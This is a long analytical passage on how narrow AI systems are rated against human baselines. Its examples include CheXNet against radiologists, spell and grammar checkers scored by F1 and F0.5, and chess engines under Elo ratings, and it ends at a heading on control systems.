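Legislators can't publish several ratings and let readers choose. The European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide "general-purpose" AI models to keep technical documentation and publish a summary of the training data, among other things. It defines these models partly by their ability to competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks". Applying that definition directly would mean counting tasks, and the count depends on how finely someone divides them. *Defining AI Agents* describes a scheme with the same problem, which grades generality by the number and diversity of tasks an agent has mastered.

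The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*, issued in July 2025, mostly avoid counting tasks. They treat a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Training compute is much easier to measure than a range of tasks, but it is only a proxy. The Commission therefore calls the criterion indicative and allows exceptions in both directions.

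One of the Commission's examples is a model trained specifically to transcribe speech. Such a model can pass the compute threshold and generates text, but the Commission places it outside the definition because it can competently perform only a narrow set of tasks. Models built for playing games or forecasting the weather are also outside. These exclusions are sensible, but they rest on a judgement about tasks, which the compute threshold was meant to replace. A transcription model may handle fifty languages, medical dictation and courtroom arguments, which employers would treat as several different jobs. The Commission still classes the model as narrow, presumably because all of these uses turn speech into text.

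## Who counts as skilled, and how many people practise the task

A transcription program may look excellent compared with office workers and poor compared with court stenographers. So even when a tester has specified the task, a narrow system's rating depends on who is in the reference population, how many they are and how hard they have trained. These effects are easy to confuse because the people who practise a task seriously are usually both few and highly trained.

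### A program and four radiologists

In *CheXNet* (2017), Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues described a neural network that detects pneumonia on chest X-rays "at a level exceeding practicing radiologists". They tested it on 420 X-rays against four radiologists at Stanford University, who had 4, 7, 25 and 28 years of experience.

The F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1, combines two proportions: how many of the X-rays that a reader marks as pneumonia really show it, and how many of the pneumonia cases the reader finds. CheXNet scored 0.435. The four radiologists scored 0.356, 0.365, 0.383 and 0.442, so the program beat three of them.

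Among these four people, CheXNet is at the 75th percentile, which would make it Competent. Comparing it with all adults, on the same 420 X-rays, would make it Exceptional, which is two levels higher. Fewer than one adult in a hundred is a doctor, let alone a radiologist, and almost nobody else can read a chest X-ray, so a program that beats three in four radiologists beats more than 99% of people.

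Even the 75th percentile is very uncertain. CheXNet beat three of the four radiologists. If those four were a random sample of their profession, the 95% confidence interval for the share of radiologists it beats would run from 19% to 99%. Rajpurkar and colleagues found that the program's lead over the four radiologists' average score of 0.387 was statistically significant, but they calculated this by repeatedly resampling the X-rays. This accounts for how the same four people might have compared with the program on other X-rays, but not for how other radiologists would have done.

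The testers also had no independent record of which patients had pneumonia, so they marked each reader's answers against those of the other readers, including the program. A high score therefore means agreement with the other readers, and a radiologist who spotted a case that everyone else missed would lose marks for it. None of the readers saw the patient's medical history or a side view of the chest, although Rajpurkar and colleagues note that up to 15% of accurate diagnoses need the side view.

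The right comparison group depends on who would otherwise read the X-rays. A hospital that employs radiologists needs to know how the program compares with them. But Rajpurkar and colleagues cite a World Health Organization estimate that two thirds of the world's people have no access to radiology. In a clinic without a radiologist, the alternative may be a nurse or a general doctor, so a percentile among nurses and general doctors would be more useful. Probably no one needs the percentile among all adults, since clinics don't ask untrained people to read X-rays.

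### Most people, skilled adults and top scientists

Under Morris and colleagues' rule about skilled adults, CheXNet should be compared with radiologists, or at least doctors. If it were compared with "most people", the looser standard they applied to DALL-E 2, it would rate well above Expert. "Most" is also less demanding because it requires only more than half, while Expert requires 90%.

"Levels of AGI" does not place DALL-E 2 at the next level because it drew hands with the wrong number of fingers and produced illegible text. Illustrators seldom make such mistakes, so the comparison at this boundary seems to be with professionals. For AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, the paper uses another group, "the world's top scientists". A reader who sees only the table can't tell that the comparison group changes from one entry to the next.

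Burnell and colleagues present their wider sample, adults with at least an upper secondary education, as a compromise. They want to sample widely to capture the full range of human ability, but they also want to predict how systems will perform in real situations, which often require knowledge that people have only by adulthood and usually get from formal education. Romero and colleagues go further and calibrate their scales to the whole world's population.

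A broad sample of people is a poor baseline for a specialist skill, even if it suits memory or attention. A representative sample of 1,000 adults would probably contain no radiologists, so any program that had learned a little about X-rays would rank near the top. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem, writing that even a highly representative sample is unlikely to capture the full scope of human capabilities, and that a system at the 99th percentile would therefore need further scrutiny.

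The "skilled adults" rule avoids this but leaves the required amount of skill open, which can change a chess program's level. Chess players have ratings calculated from their results against one another. For *Anyone for chess?*, Hjort (2026) obtained the ratings of all 15,424 active players rated at least 2,100 on the International Chess Federation's January 2026 list. About half of them were above 2,210. A program rated 2,210 would be Competent compared with this group. If the tester also counted 100,000 weaker club players, the same program would be stronger than about 93% of the larger group and be rated Expert. Club players do have the relevant skill, in the sense that they know the game and play it regularly.

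### How testers measure people

Many tests of AI systems come with a "human baseline", which is people's score on the same questions. In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) examined the baselines behind earlier claims that programs had surpassed people at understanding language. On SuperGLUE, a set of ten language-understanding tests, the best programs had beaten the human score on six.

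The human scores were often weak evidence. In six of the ten tests, people answered only 100 questions, which in one case was 3% of the questions the programs had to answer. On another test, the workers earned an average of $3.60 an hour. On a third, where the pay is unknown, people got 18% of the yes-or-no questions wrong, which suggests that some of them were not trying very hard or that some of the official answers were wrong.

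Other choices made the human score too high to represent a typical person. On most of the tests, several people answered each question and the testers counted the majority's answer. Majority answers usually contain fewer mistakes than individual ones, so a program could score below the human baseline and still beat every person in the group. A single baseline also can't give a percentile, because it doesn't show how widely people's scores vary.

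Newer tests still report human baselines poorly. *HumanVQA* (2026) audits 101 benchmarks from a software kit for testing models that interpret images. Forty-nine had a human baseline, and only one of those stated how much time people had. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' abilities in chemistry and biology, requires the number of human participants, their qualifications, how they were recruited and how their conditions differed from the AI's. A company that has no human baseline is supposed to explain why.

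Even careful testers can shift a human baseline by choosing the questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) describes a test of tasks that people should find easy. Four people tried each of 315 candidate questions, using only pen and paper or a plain scratchpad, and 80.3% of their answers were correct. The testers then dropped every question that fewer than three of the four had solved, and kept 136 of the rest. People's accuracy on these was 90.8%. A model that scored 85% on both sets would be above the human average on the first and below it on the second.

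Dropping the hard questions makes sense for a test of easy tasks. But the 90.8% comes from the same answers the testers used to select the questions, and that selection guaranteed a score of at least 75%. Four new people would probably do somewhat worse.

### Why the best of many tends to beat the best of few

The Competent, Expert and Exceptional levels depend on what share of people a program matches or beats. Superhuman depends on the best person, and large groups tend to have better champions than small ones. *What gender gap in chess?*, a ChessBase article by Wei Ji Ma, illustrates this with random numbers. If ten people each draw a number from 1 to 100, the highest is 91.4 on average, compared with 67.2 if only two people draw. The larger group has more chances of a high number, even though the average draw is the same in both groups.

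Suppose that skill at a task follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The expected skill of the best of n people is then

E(best of n) = μ + e(n) × σ,

where e(n) grows with n. As Gwern, in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, explains, e(n) has no exact formula, but there are good approximations. One comes from Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, and holds for groups of up to 100 million:

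e(n) ≈ (0.2069 × ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴

For 100 people, ln n is 4.61 and ln(ln n) is 1.53. The term in brackets is 1.258, and its fourth power is 2.50, so the best of 100 people should be about two and a half standard deviations above the mean.

The table gives the formula's results for larger groups. It also includes one program whose performance is fixed at four standard deviations above the mean. In a normal distribution, 99.9968% of people fall below that point, so the chance that the program beats all n people is 0.999968 to the power n.

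| People who practise the task | Expected best person (standard deviations above the mean) | Chance that the program beats everyone | Expected number of people ahead of the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.5 | 99.7% | 0.003 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 97% | 0.03 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 73% | 0.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | practically zero | 32 |

The program is almost certainly Superhuman if 1,000 people practise the task, but only Exceptional if a million do, because about 32 of them would be better than it. Its percentile is nearly the same in both cases.

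This limits the fourth premise of the objection to narrow ratings, which is that a level changes with how many people practise the task. The number of people has almost no effect on Competent, Expert and Exceptional, except in tiny groups where one person is more than 1% of the total. It has a large effect on Superhuman and on anything else that depends on a maximum, such as a world record.

Luck also affects how good the best person is. Grossmann calculated that the best of 1,000 people will be between 2.68 and 4.05 standard deviations above the mean 95% of the time. Two equally popular tasks could therefore have champions more than one standard deviation apart by chance alone, and a program 3.5 standard deviations above the mean might be Superhuman at one task and not at the other. Burnell and colleagues considered asking a system to match the best person in their sample. They noted that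 this would be a somewhat stronger test than the 99th percentile, but that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify.

### What chess ratings show about numbers

The calculation assumes that large and small groups have the same distribution of skill. Chess is a good test of this assumption because groups of very different sizes play the same game and all the players have ratings. Most of the research compares men with women, who are a small minority of tournament players.

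Charness and Gerchak (1996), in *Participation Rates and Maximal Performance*, proposed a rule of thumb that the best player's expected level rises by about 0.7 standard deviations each time a group grows tenfold. This fits the step from 100 to 1,000 people in the table, though later steps are smaller. They found that the rule very closely predicted the gaps between top men and top women, and between the top players of different countries.

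The best-known study, by Bilalić, Smallbone and colleagues (2008), used German data to compare the 100 highest-rated men with the 100 highest-rated women. It is titled *Why are the best women so good at chess?* *Why Men Rank Higher than Women at Chess (It’s Not Biological)*, in Chess Daily News, gives the sample as 113,386 men and 7,013 women, or about 16 men for every woman. If both groups had identical distributions, the formula above would place the best man about 0.65 standard deviations ahead of the best woman. Bilalić and colleagues did a similar calculation for the top 100 pairs and concluded that the difference in the number of players accounted for 96% of the actual gap.

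Michael Knapp criticised this result in a published comment, which the chess grandmaster and economist David Smerdon summarises in *Men, Women and Nigel Short 2*. Knapp objected that a normal distribution poorly predicts the ratings of the very best players, whom the study is about. He preferred to use ranks, asking how many men would be ahead of the leading women if men and women appeared on the list in random order.

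Hjort's figures allow a rough version of that test. Of his 15,424 strong players, 753 are women. If these players were ranked at random, the best woman would be about 20th on average, and the chance of no women in the top 100 would be about 0.7%. In January 2026 the top 100 were all men. Among players this strong, the smaller number of women is therefore unlikely to explain the gap by itself.

Smerdon answers that ranks discard information. When he wrote, the world's top player was 70 points ahead of the second, who was one point ahead of the third, but a ranking treats these two gaps as equal. He accepts Knapp's complaint about the extremes but points out that it applies to almost any use of the normal distribution, including IQ tests.

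Later work has mostly weakened the claim that participation numbers explain nearly all of the gap between male and female chess ratings. *Sex differences in chess performance* reports meaningful differences in ratings that participation did not account for. In *Searching for the Queen’s Gambit*, Kisida, Pepper and colleagues (2025) followed 106,398 young American players. They pooled the boys and girls, drew random groups of the original sizes 10,000 times and compared the resulting gaps with the real ones. Within the top 1%, the difference in numbers explained very little of the gap.

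That simulation weakens Bilalić and colleagues' case less than it appears to, because it compared percentiles. The 99th percentile of a large group is about the same as that of a smaller group with the same distribution, so a difference in size was unlikely to explain much. Size can explain more in a comparison of each group's 100 best players, because 100 players are a much smaller share of the larger group.

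Kisida and colleagues' other evidence is stronger. Girls' ratings were lower than boys' throughout the range, by 186 points at the median in the first year that players had a reliable rating. The two groups therefore did not have the same distribution, as the argument from numbers requires them to. The pattern may not hold everywhere, since Ma found that adult Indian women played as well as Indian men on average.

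Hjort considers the difference in the spread of ability a more important cause of the gap between men and women at the top than the number of players. Among players rated above 2,100, the standard deviation is about 120 points for men and 98 for women. To show how much spread can matter, he imagines two countries of a million people each, where the average score on some test is 100 but the standard deviation is 15 in one and 16 in the other. The formula gives best scores of about 173 and 178. The first country would need more than five million people to match the second's best score.

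None of these studies settles why the distributions differ, but narrow ratings don't depend on the answer. The research does show that to correct a Superhuman rating for the size of the field, a tester needs the mean and spread of skill as well as the number of people. Few tasks have anything like chess ratings from which to estimate the mean and spread.

### How hard people have trained

Training changes a group's mean skill, and often the spread, even if its members stay the same. Kisida and colleagues found that each extra tournament game was associated with a gain of about 2 rating points, with similar gains for girls and boys. At that rate, playing 50 more games in a year would add about 100 points. If every player in a country did this, a chess program of fixed strength would beat fewer of them, even though the players were the same.

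The best member of a small, well-trained group can also outperform the best member of a large one. If a million amateurs and 1,000 professionals have the same spread of ability, but the average professional is two standard deviations above the average amateur, the best amateur should be about 4.9 standard deviations above the amateur mean and the best professional about 5.2. A program at 5.0 would probably beat all the amateurs but lose to at least one professional.

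The amount of training behind "human level" varies greatly between tasks. For six of the SuperGLUE tests, people practised on 30 sample questions per test before being measured. One of the radiologists in the CheXNet study had been practising for 28 years. Beating people who have just learned a task may well be a smaller achievement than beating people who have made it their career. Perhaps nobody has ever been really good at answering SuperGLUE questions, because nobody has had a reason to try.

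The term "skilled adults" is harder to apply to a new or artificial task. A tester could pay people to practise for several months before the comparison, which would produce a more demanding baseline, but the tester would then be deciding how skilled those people could become.

### Tasks that nobody practises

Some tasks have no human practitioners because they require reacting faster than people can or interpreting signals that people can't. Morris and colleagues mention decoding thoughts from brain activity and communicating with animals by analysing their calls. They argue that a system with such abilities would "by definition outperform all humans".

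AlphaFold, which the scale rates Superhuman, is close to this case. Scientists rarely try to predict a protein's structure unaided. They usually find it by experiment, for instance by passing X-rays through crystals of the protein, or use software to predict it. If the comparison allows laboratories, AlphaFold doesn't outperform everyone, because testers treat the experimental structures as the correct answers when they score its predictions. If it allows software, AlphaFold is in effect being compared with other programs. If it allows neither, there are hardly any people to compare AlphaFold with.

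Taken literally, the "skilled adults" rule cannot rate a program when no adult has the skill. Calculating a percentile would mean dividing zero by zero. The statement "this program beats every skilled adult" would be true of any program, even one that printed random guesses, because there would be no skilled adults to beat.

Morris and colleagues avoid this at Level 5 by comparing the system with all humans, whether or not they have the skill. People without the skill then count as failing the task, so any program that succeeds even slightly outperforms them. Suppose no human can interpret a whale's calls, but one program correctly interprets 95% of them and another interprets 2%. Both programs are Superhuman, and the scale has no higher level for the better one.

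One response is to stop comparing the program with people. Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, distinguishes a score on a test from a measure of what a system can handle. If one program scores 80% on a set of mazes and another scores 50%, the first did better, but both may be poor if the mazes were easy. A tester could instead report the largest maze that a program reliably solves, which requires no human competitors. For AlphaFold, a tester could report how accurately it predicts the structures of proteins of various sizes and kinds. Such a measure would be more informative than "Superhuman", but it would replace the narrow rating rather than fix it.

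A better defence of AlphaFold's rating is that a task can have no skilled practitioners because people tried it and failed. Researchers with strong reasons to succeed, many of them very able, spent decades trying to predict protein structures from sequences. Their failure is evidence of how difficult the task is, even though it gives no percentile. There is no such evidence for a task invented last week, or for copying the output of a broken spell checker.

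This defence works only if the rating comes with a history of who attempted the task, for how long and with what tools. For whale calls, the history would include the biologists who have studied them. That history still wouldn't distinguish the program that interprets 95% of the calls from the one that interprets 2%, so a tester would have to report those percentages too.

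## A spell checker and a chess engine compared

Many millions of people can spell or play chess, so a tester can easily find people to compare with Grammarly or Stockfish. Scoring is harder for spelling because two good editors can correct the same sentence differently and both be right, while a chess game ends in a win, a loss or a draw under written rules.

### How a program finds a spelling mistake

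The simplest spell checkers look up every word in a list and flag any that aren't there. A longer list isn't always better. If it includes "baht", the currency of Thailand, the checker will accept that word from someone who meant to type "bath".

To suggest a correction, the checker looks for listed words that resemble the misspelling. The usual measure is edit distance, the smallest number of letter insertions, deletions or replacements that turns one word into the other. The nearest word isn't always the right one. *An In-Depth Comparison of 14 Spelling Correction Tools on a Common Benchmark* (Näther, 2020) points out that "taht" is two edits from "that", because swapping two neighbouring letters counts as two replacements. It is only one edit from "taut". Checkers therefore also take into account how common each candidate is, how similar it sounds and which keys are close together on the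 keyboard.

A word list can't detect a mistake that is itself a word, such as "form" for "from" or "their" for "there". These are called real-word errors, whereas "taht" is a non-word error. Jerrold Zar made fun of this limitation in a 1992 poem that begins "Eye have a spelling chequer". Almost every line contains several mistakes, and a simple checker accepts nearly all of them.

A program needs a context model to catch real-word errors. The model estimates how well each word fits the words around it. In "the shop is over their", it should assign a much higher probability to "there". *LipSpell* (2026) describes a recent checker that does not use context, so that it can run fast and give suggestions that users can easily trace. The checker leaves confusions between "their" and "there" to larger models.

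Grammar errors also consist of real words. The writer may have chosen the right word but the wrong form, as in "she walk", or left a word out. Ranalli and Yamashita (2022) note in *Automated written corrective feedback* that tools like Grammarly may be able to find more types of learners' errors than simpler checkers like the one in Microsoft Word. A rating for Grammarly could therefore cover non-words, real-word errors, grammar errors or some mixture of the three.

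### Precision, recall and the F0.5 score

A spell checker can fail by missing an error or by flagging correct text. Recall is the share of real errors it finds, and precision is the share of its flags that are real errors. Suppose a text contains 20 errors. Checker A flags 16 places, 12 of which are real errors, so its precision is 12/16, or 75%, and its recall is 12/20, or 60%. Checker B flags 30 places, 18 of which are real errors, so its precision is 60% and its recall is 90%.

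The F1 score, which the CheXNet study used for X-rays, gives precision and recall equal weight. Researchers who study grammar correction usually prefer F0.5, which gives precision more weight. Both scores come from the same formula, where P is precision, R is recall and β sets the balance between them:

F = (1 + β²) × P × R / (β² × P + R)

With β = 0.5, Checker A's score is

1.25 × 0.75 × 0.60 / (0.25 × 0.75 + 0.60) = 0.71.

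Checker B scores only 0.64. With β = 1 the order reverses, and B leads by 0.72 to 0.67.

Either choice can be sensible. A language learner may believe a false alarm and learn something wrong, so a teacher would probably want Checker A. A newspaper's editors can dismiss a false alarm in a few seconds, but a missed error goes to print, so they may well prefer Checker B.

### Three proofreaders and a Danish checker

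For *Man or machine*, Bick, Blom and colleagues (2024) asked three language professionals to look for errors in about 200,000 words of Danish newspaper text, half from 1999 and half from 2019. The researchers also ran DanProof, a checker based on word lists and hand-written grammar rules, on the same articles. The table gives their results as percentages, along with F0.5 scores calculated from their precision and recall figures.

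| | 1999: recall / precision | 1999: F1 | 1999: F0.5 | 2019: recall / precision | 2019: F1 | 2019: F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proofreader A | 46.4 / 94.8 | 62.3 | 78.4 | 41.2 / 98.0 | 58.0 | 76.8 |
| Proofreader B | 48.0 / 88.2 | 62.2 | 75.5 | 35.6 / 91.2 | 51.2 | 69.5 |
| Proofreader C | 57.1 / 97.0 | 71.9 | 85.1 | 43.8 / 100 | 60.9 | 79.6 |
| DanProof | 73.3 / 82.5 | 77.6 | 80.5 | 71.7 / 64.0 | 67.6 | 65.4 |

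Each proofreader missed between 43% and 64% of the errors, while DanProof missed fewer than 30%. But the proofreaders seldom flagged correct text, whereas more than a third of DanProof's flags in the 2019 articles were false alarms.

DanProof beats all three people on F1 in both years. On F0.5, it beats two of them in 1999 and none in 2019. Three people are too few to establish a percentile, but if they did represent their profession, DanProof would be better than every proofreader on the 2019 articles by F1 and worse than every proofreader by F0.5.

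The frequency of errors in the text also affects the result. Errors made up 0.52% of the words in 1999 but 0.23% in 2019, perhaps because newspapers had started using better spell checkers. With fewer errors, a larger share of DanProof's flags were false. Bick and colleagues point out that in a newspaper with no errors, every flag would be false and precision would be zero. The same checker could therefore deserve a high rating on students' essays and a low one on carefully edited articles.

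The recall figures are probably too high for both the proofreaders and DanProof. The answer key consisted of errors that at least one proofreader or DanProof had flagged and that the group then confirmed, so it left out any error that they all missed.

### Better than everyone at one kind of error

DanProof's results varied greatly by type of error. In the 2019 articles, it found 95% of the apostrophe errors with no false alarms, but only 35% of the missing, extra or wrong words. Bick and colleagues don't break down the proofreaders' results this way, so DanProof can't be given a separate percentile for each type.

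A simple word-list spell checker flags every string of letters that isn't in its list, no matter how long the text is. People can't keep that up. Suppose a careful proofreader has a 95% chance of noticing each non-word. The chance of finding all of them is 60% if the text contains 10 and only 0.6% if it contains 100. In a long enough text, the checker will find more non-words than any person. But it will miss every real-word error, such as "their" for "there", because those words are in its list. A child who notices even one does better on those errors.

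Adding a context model reduces the program's imbalance but may not remove it. Suppose a product finds every non-word and 40% of real-word errors, while the best human proofreader finds 90% of non-words and 80% of real-word errors. In a text where nine in ten errors are non-words, the product finds 94% of all errors and the proofreader 89%. In a text where half are non-words, the product finds 70% and the proofreader 85%. The product is therefore superhuman on the first text but not on the second.

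### Ten experts and fifty essays

Bick and colleagues could settle many disagreements by consulting Denmark's official spelling dictionary. English grammar has no such authority, and a clumsy sentence can have many acceptable corrections. For *How Far are We from Fully Automatic High Quality Grammatical Error Correction?*, Bryant and Ng (2015) collected ten people's corrections of the same 50 essays by students in Singapore. All ten were native speakers of British English, and many had experience in language teaching, proofreading or linguistics.

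One of the ten made 2,391 changes and another made 5,560. In a sentence that began "To put it in the nutshell", eight replaced "the" with "a", one wrote "In summary" and one left the phrase alone. All ten versions of the whole sentence were different.

Bryant and Ng then scored each person as if they were a program, using the others' corrections as the answer key. Where the key had several versions of a sentence, they used the one that gave the highest score. The average F0.5, out of 100, was 46 with one other person's corrections as the key, 57 with two and 73 with nine. The correctors were equally skilled each time, but a larger key was more likely to include the changes they had made.

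A program's score therefore means little unless the tester also reports how people score against a similar key. Bryant and Ng suggested dividing the program's score by the human average. The best program in a 2014 competition scored 53 against all the possible keys of nine people, which is 74% of the human average. This is fairer than comparing the program with a perfect score, but like any comparison with an average, it doesn't give a percentile.

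The experts agreed much more about some types of error than others. When Bryant and Ng scored each type separately against nine people, the average score was almost 90 for singular and plural nouns and for subject-verb agreement. It was far lower for word choice, where several alternatives are often acceptable. Experts can also disagree about how to classify an error. In *METC* (2026), a study of software that labels errors by type, pairs of professional annotators agreed on only 65.1% of their verdicts about the English labels.

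### Language models and dedicated correctors

*Near Human-Level Performance in Grammatical Error Correction with Hybrid Machine Translation* (2018) describes a system that scored nearly 100% of the human average on Bryant and Ng's essays. It found fewer errors than people did but made up for this with high precision, which F0.5 rewards.

Developers can now ask a general language model to correct a text, or fine-tune one by training it further on corrected sentences. Labib, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested both approaches with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, in *Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of LLMs for Grammatical Error Correction*. GPT-4o had an F0.5 of 46 when they only asked for corrections and 66 after fine-tuning. Five earlier systems built for correction scored between 53 and 59.

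Fine-tuned GPT-4o was also very uneven, correcting 96% of spelling errors but only 41% of wrongly chosen nouns and 48% of wrongly chosen verbs.

With newer models, fine-tuning matters much less. Karpo and Chernodub (2026), in *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections*, tested Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on a standard set of 4,477 sentences. With instructions that listed what to change and what to leave alone, it scored 78.3, while the best single fine-tuned model, from 2025, had scored 78.7. When told only to fix all the errors, it scored about 56, because it also rewrote sentences that were already correct. Giving it 15 sentences at a time also made it change less.

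Karpo and Chernodub also used the essays from Bryant and Ng's study, with the official answer key by two correctors. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 48 with the plain request and 67 with the best instructions, while the average expert scored 57 against two other people. So the model does worse or better than the average expert depending on the wording of the request. The comparison is approximate because the expert average covers every possible pair of correctors, not just the official pair. The essays are also public, so Gemini may have seen them in training.

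Even the best scores may understate how good the corrections are. Labib and colleagues examined 1,730 cases in which fine-tuned GPT-4o's correction differed from the answer key. They judged GPT-4o's version better in 36%, the two equally good in 38% and the key better in 26%. Two other language models made most of these judgments, and people decided the cases where the models disagreed.

Language models do worse on harder sentences. *M-GATE* (2026), a test in several languages, uses sentences chosen because they tend to fool these models. Half contain a grammatical error, and most models did little better than guessing at telling which ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 did best. On average, the models were more likely to miss an error than to invent one, the opposite of what Karpo and Chernodub found with their plain request.

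### How a chess engine chooses a move

A chess engine combines search with evaluation. It works through its possible moves, the opponent's replies, its own next moves and so on, to a certain depth. It then gives each resulting position a number, which is positive if the engine is ahead and negative if it is behind. In Stockfish, a small neural network designed for ordinary processors produces these numbers.

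Suppose the engine has two possible moves, and the opponent has two replies to each. The replies to the first move lead to positions worth +3 and −1 for the engine, and the replies to the second lead to positions worth +1 and +0.5. The engine assumes the opponent will choose the reply with the lower value, so it scores the first move −1 and the second +0.5, and plays the second.

The engine can also skip much of the work. If it has already found that the second move guarantees at least +0.5, it can reject the first as soon as it finds the reply worth −1. It doesn't need to examine the other reply, because no score for that reply could make the first move better. This shortcut, called alpha–beta pruning, lets the engine search deeper in the same time.

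Good evaluation can make up for a much slower search. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions per second. In 2009 Pocket Fritz 4, a program running on a mobile phone, examined fewer than 20,000. It scored nine wins and a draw at a tournament in Buenos Aires, a performance rating of 2,898. The usual estimate for Deep Blue is 2,880 or a little lower.

### Elo ratings

Those figures are Elo ratings, which are calculated from players' results and the strength of their opponents. Nobody has to judge whether the moves were good. If a player has rating R and the opponent has rating S, the player's expected score per game is

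E = 1 / (1 + 10^((S − R)/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. Players with equal ratings should each average 0.5. After a game, the player's rating rises if the result was better than expected and falls if it was worse. The change is the difference between the actual and expected scores, multiplied by a fixed number, which is 10 for most top players.

The best human rating is now around 2,840, and people often quote about 3,700 for the best engines. The gap is 860 points, so the human's expected score is

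1 / (1 + 10^(860/400)) = 1 / (1 + 141) ≈ 0.007,

or 0.7%. In a match of 1,000 games, the human would expect about 7 points, for example from 14 draws and 986 losses.

### Why engines and people are on separate lists

The 0.7% is less precise than it looks because the two ratings come from separate groups of players. Human ratings come from games between people, and the International Chess Federation (FIDE) doesn't count games against computers. It attributed the main changes in its September rating list to events such as the Sinquefield Cup, a tournament for top grandmasters (FIDE, 2026). Engine ratings come from games between engines, which volunteers run on their own machines.

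The Elo formula uses only the difference between two ratings. If testers added 1,000 points to every engine's rating, the formula would predict the same results between engines, but the world's best player would appear to have far less chance against them. People and engines would have to play each other regularly to be rated on one scale. Top players have had little reason to play engines since 2006, when the world champion Vladimir Kramnik lost a match to the program Deep Fritz by four points to two.

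Engine lists don't agree with each other either. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) covers several lists run by a volunteer group. They rate Stockfish 18 at 4,093 in Fischer random chess, which shuffles the pieces on the back row, and at 3,829 in Chess324, which shuffles them but leaves the kings and rooks in place. An older list from another group, *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2022-12* (2022), rated Stockfish 15 at 3,574.

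By these numbers, a human rated 2,840 would have an expected score of 0.07%, 0.3% or 1.4%. Improvements to Stockfish explain some of this roughly twentyfold difference, but not the gap between the first two figures, which are for the same version. None of the three is a sound prediction, because the human rating comes from ordinary chess against people.

A chess engine can improve a lot against other engines but only slightly against people. An engine that scores 75% against its predecessor is rated about 190 points higher. If the older version scored 99% against grandmasters, the new one can improve by at most one percentage point against them.

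The Superhuman rating doesn't depend on any of these numbers. A program on a phone dominated a tournament of human players in 2009, and engines have become much stronger since. The evidence that Stockfish is stronger than any human player is overwhelming, though the size of its lead in Elo points is uncertain.

### Perfect play at noughts and crosses

A program can outperform everyone at a task only if the best people perform below the best possible level. In noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe), the best people reach that level. The game is so small that a program can search every continuation and never make a mistake, but a careful adult can also learn to avoid losing, so every game between them is a draw.

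This program already plays perfectly, so no improvement could raise its rating on DeepMind's scale. It can't be Superhuman because it doesn't do better than 100% of humans. If the tester counts people the program equals, it can reach Level 4, the same level as Deep Blue, because it matches all the careful players. If the tester counts only people the program beats, its percentile among careful players is zero.

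Stockfish is imperfect, and developers are still making chess engines stronger. Chess has roughly 10⁴⁶ legal positions, far too many to search, and nobody knows what perfect play looks like. Stockfish still earns the higher rating, Level 5, because the best people are further from perfect play than it is, so it can beat them. Reaching Level 5 therefore depends on how weak people are at the task as well as how strong the program is.

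Draughts is between these two games. In 2007 researchers proved that it ends in a draw if both sides play perfectly. A strong human can draw many games against a perfect program, but over hundreds of games even the best player will probably make a mistake. So a perfect program may only equal the champion in a short match but be Superhuman in a long one.

Checking for non-words is similar. If a text contains one obvious misspelling, a perfect checker and a careful reader will both find it. In a text as long as a novel, the reader will probably miss something that the checker finds. Grammar correction has no such clear upper limit. A perfect score would require an answer key with every acceptable version of every sentence, and Bryant and Ng's experts scored far below 100 even when the key included nine people's corrections.

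### What "Expert" and "Superhuman" report

A rating for Stockfish is easier to tie to a specific program than one for Grammarly, because Stockfish has numbered versions that anyone can download and test. Grammarly is a commercial service that changes over time, so a test from 2020 may not describe the current product. The version hardly matters for Stockfish's rating, though, because every recent version is far stronger than any person.

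The task is also much clearer for Stockfish. Nearly every sensible definition of playing chess puts it at Level 5, whether the games are fast or slow, start from the usual position or a shuffled one, or run on modest hardware. "Stockfish is Superhuman" is therefore useful even without those details. Grammarly's level could change with the mix of errors, the choice between F1 and F0.5, or whether it has to correct errors as well as find them. DanProof went from best to worst on the same articles when only the scoring rule changed.

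Stockfish's rating doesn't depend on who counts as a skilled player, because it beats the world champion. The rating is more impressive because so many people play chess seriously, which tends to produce a stronger champion. Grammarly's level, like CheXNet's, depends heavily on which people it is compared with.

Näther tested 14 correction tools on sentences from Wikipedia with errors added. According to Bick and colleagues, Grammarly did best among the products, scoring 47 out of 100 on a combined measure of finding and correcting errors. But the test didn't compare the tools with people, so Grammarly's score could be consistent with almost any level.

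Neither label shows how large the program's lead is. "Expert" implies that between 1% and 10% of skilled adults would do better, but not how much better. "Superhuman" presumably applies to all 55 engines on Banks's Fischer random list, although Stockfish 18's expected score against the lowest of them is about 92% of the points.

A defender of the levels could reply that they don't need to measure the size of a lead, because their practical use is to show whether a person could do the task better. No person could do better than Stockfish, and at least nine in ten skilled people couldn't do better than a spell checker that really is Expert. This is useful to anyone choosing between a program and a person, and the comparison means the same thing for chess as for spelling.

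The defence is good where the program would replace the person. A person now adds little to a strong chess engine, but people and programs often work together in proofreading. An editor therefore also needs to know whether a person would find errors the program missed, which an F1 score doesn't show. DanProof beat all three proofreaders on F1, yet it missed more than a quarter of the known errors, each of which was found by at least one proofreader.

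## Control systems, which few or no people can be compared with

Automatic control is the use of devices to keep a machine or process in a desired state. Examples include regulating a heater and steering a racing drone. Millions of people play chess or correct spelling, but nobody switches a heater on and off for a living. Control engineers mostly measure performance without counting how many people a device can outperform.

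### From a thermostat to a PID controller

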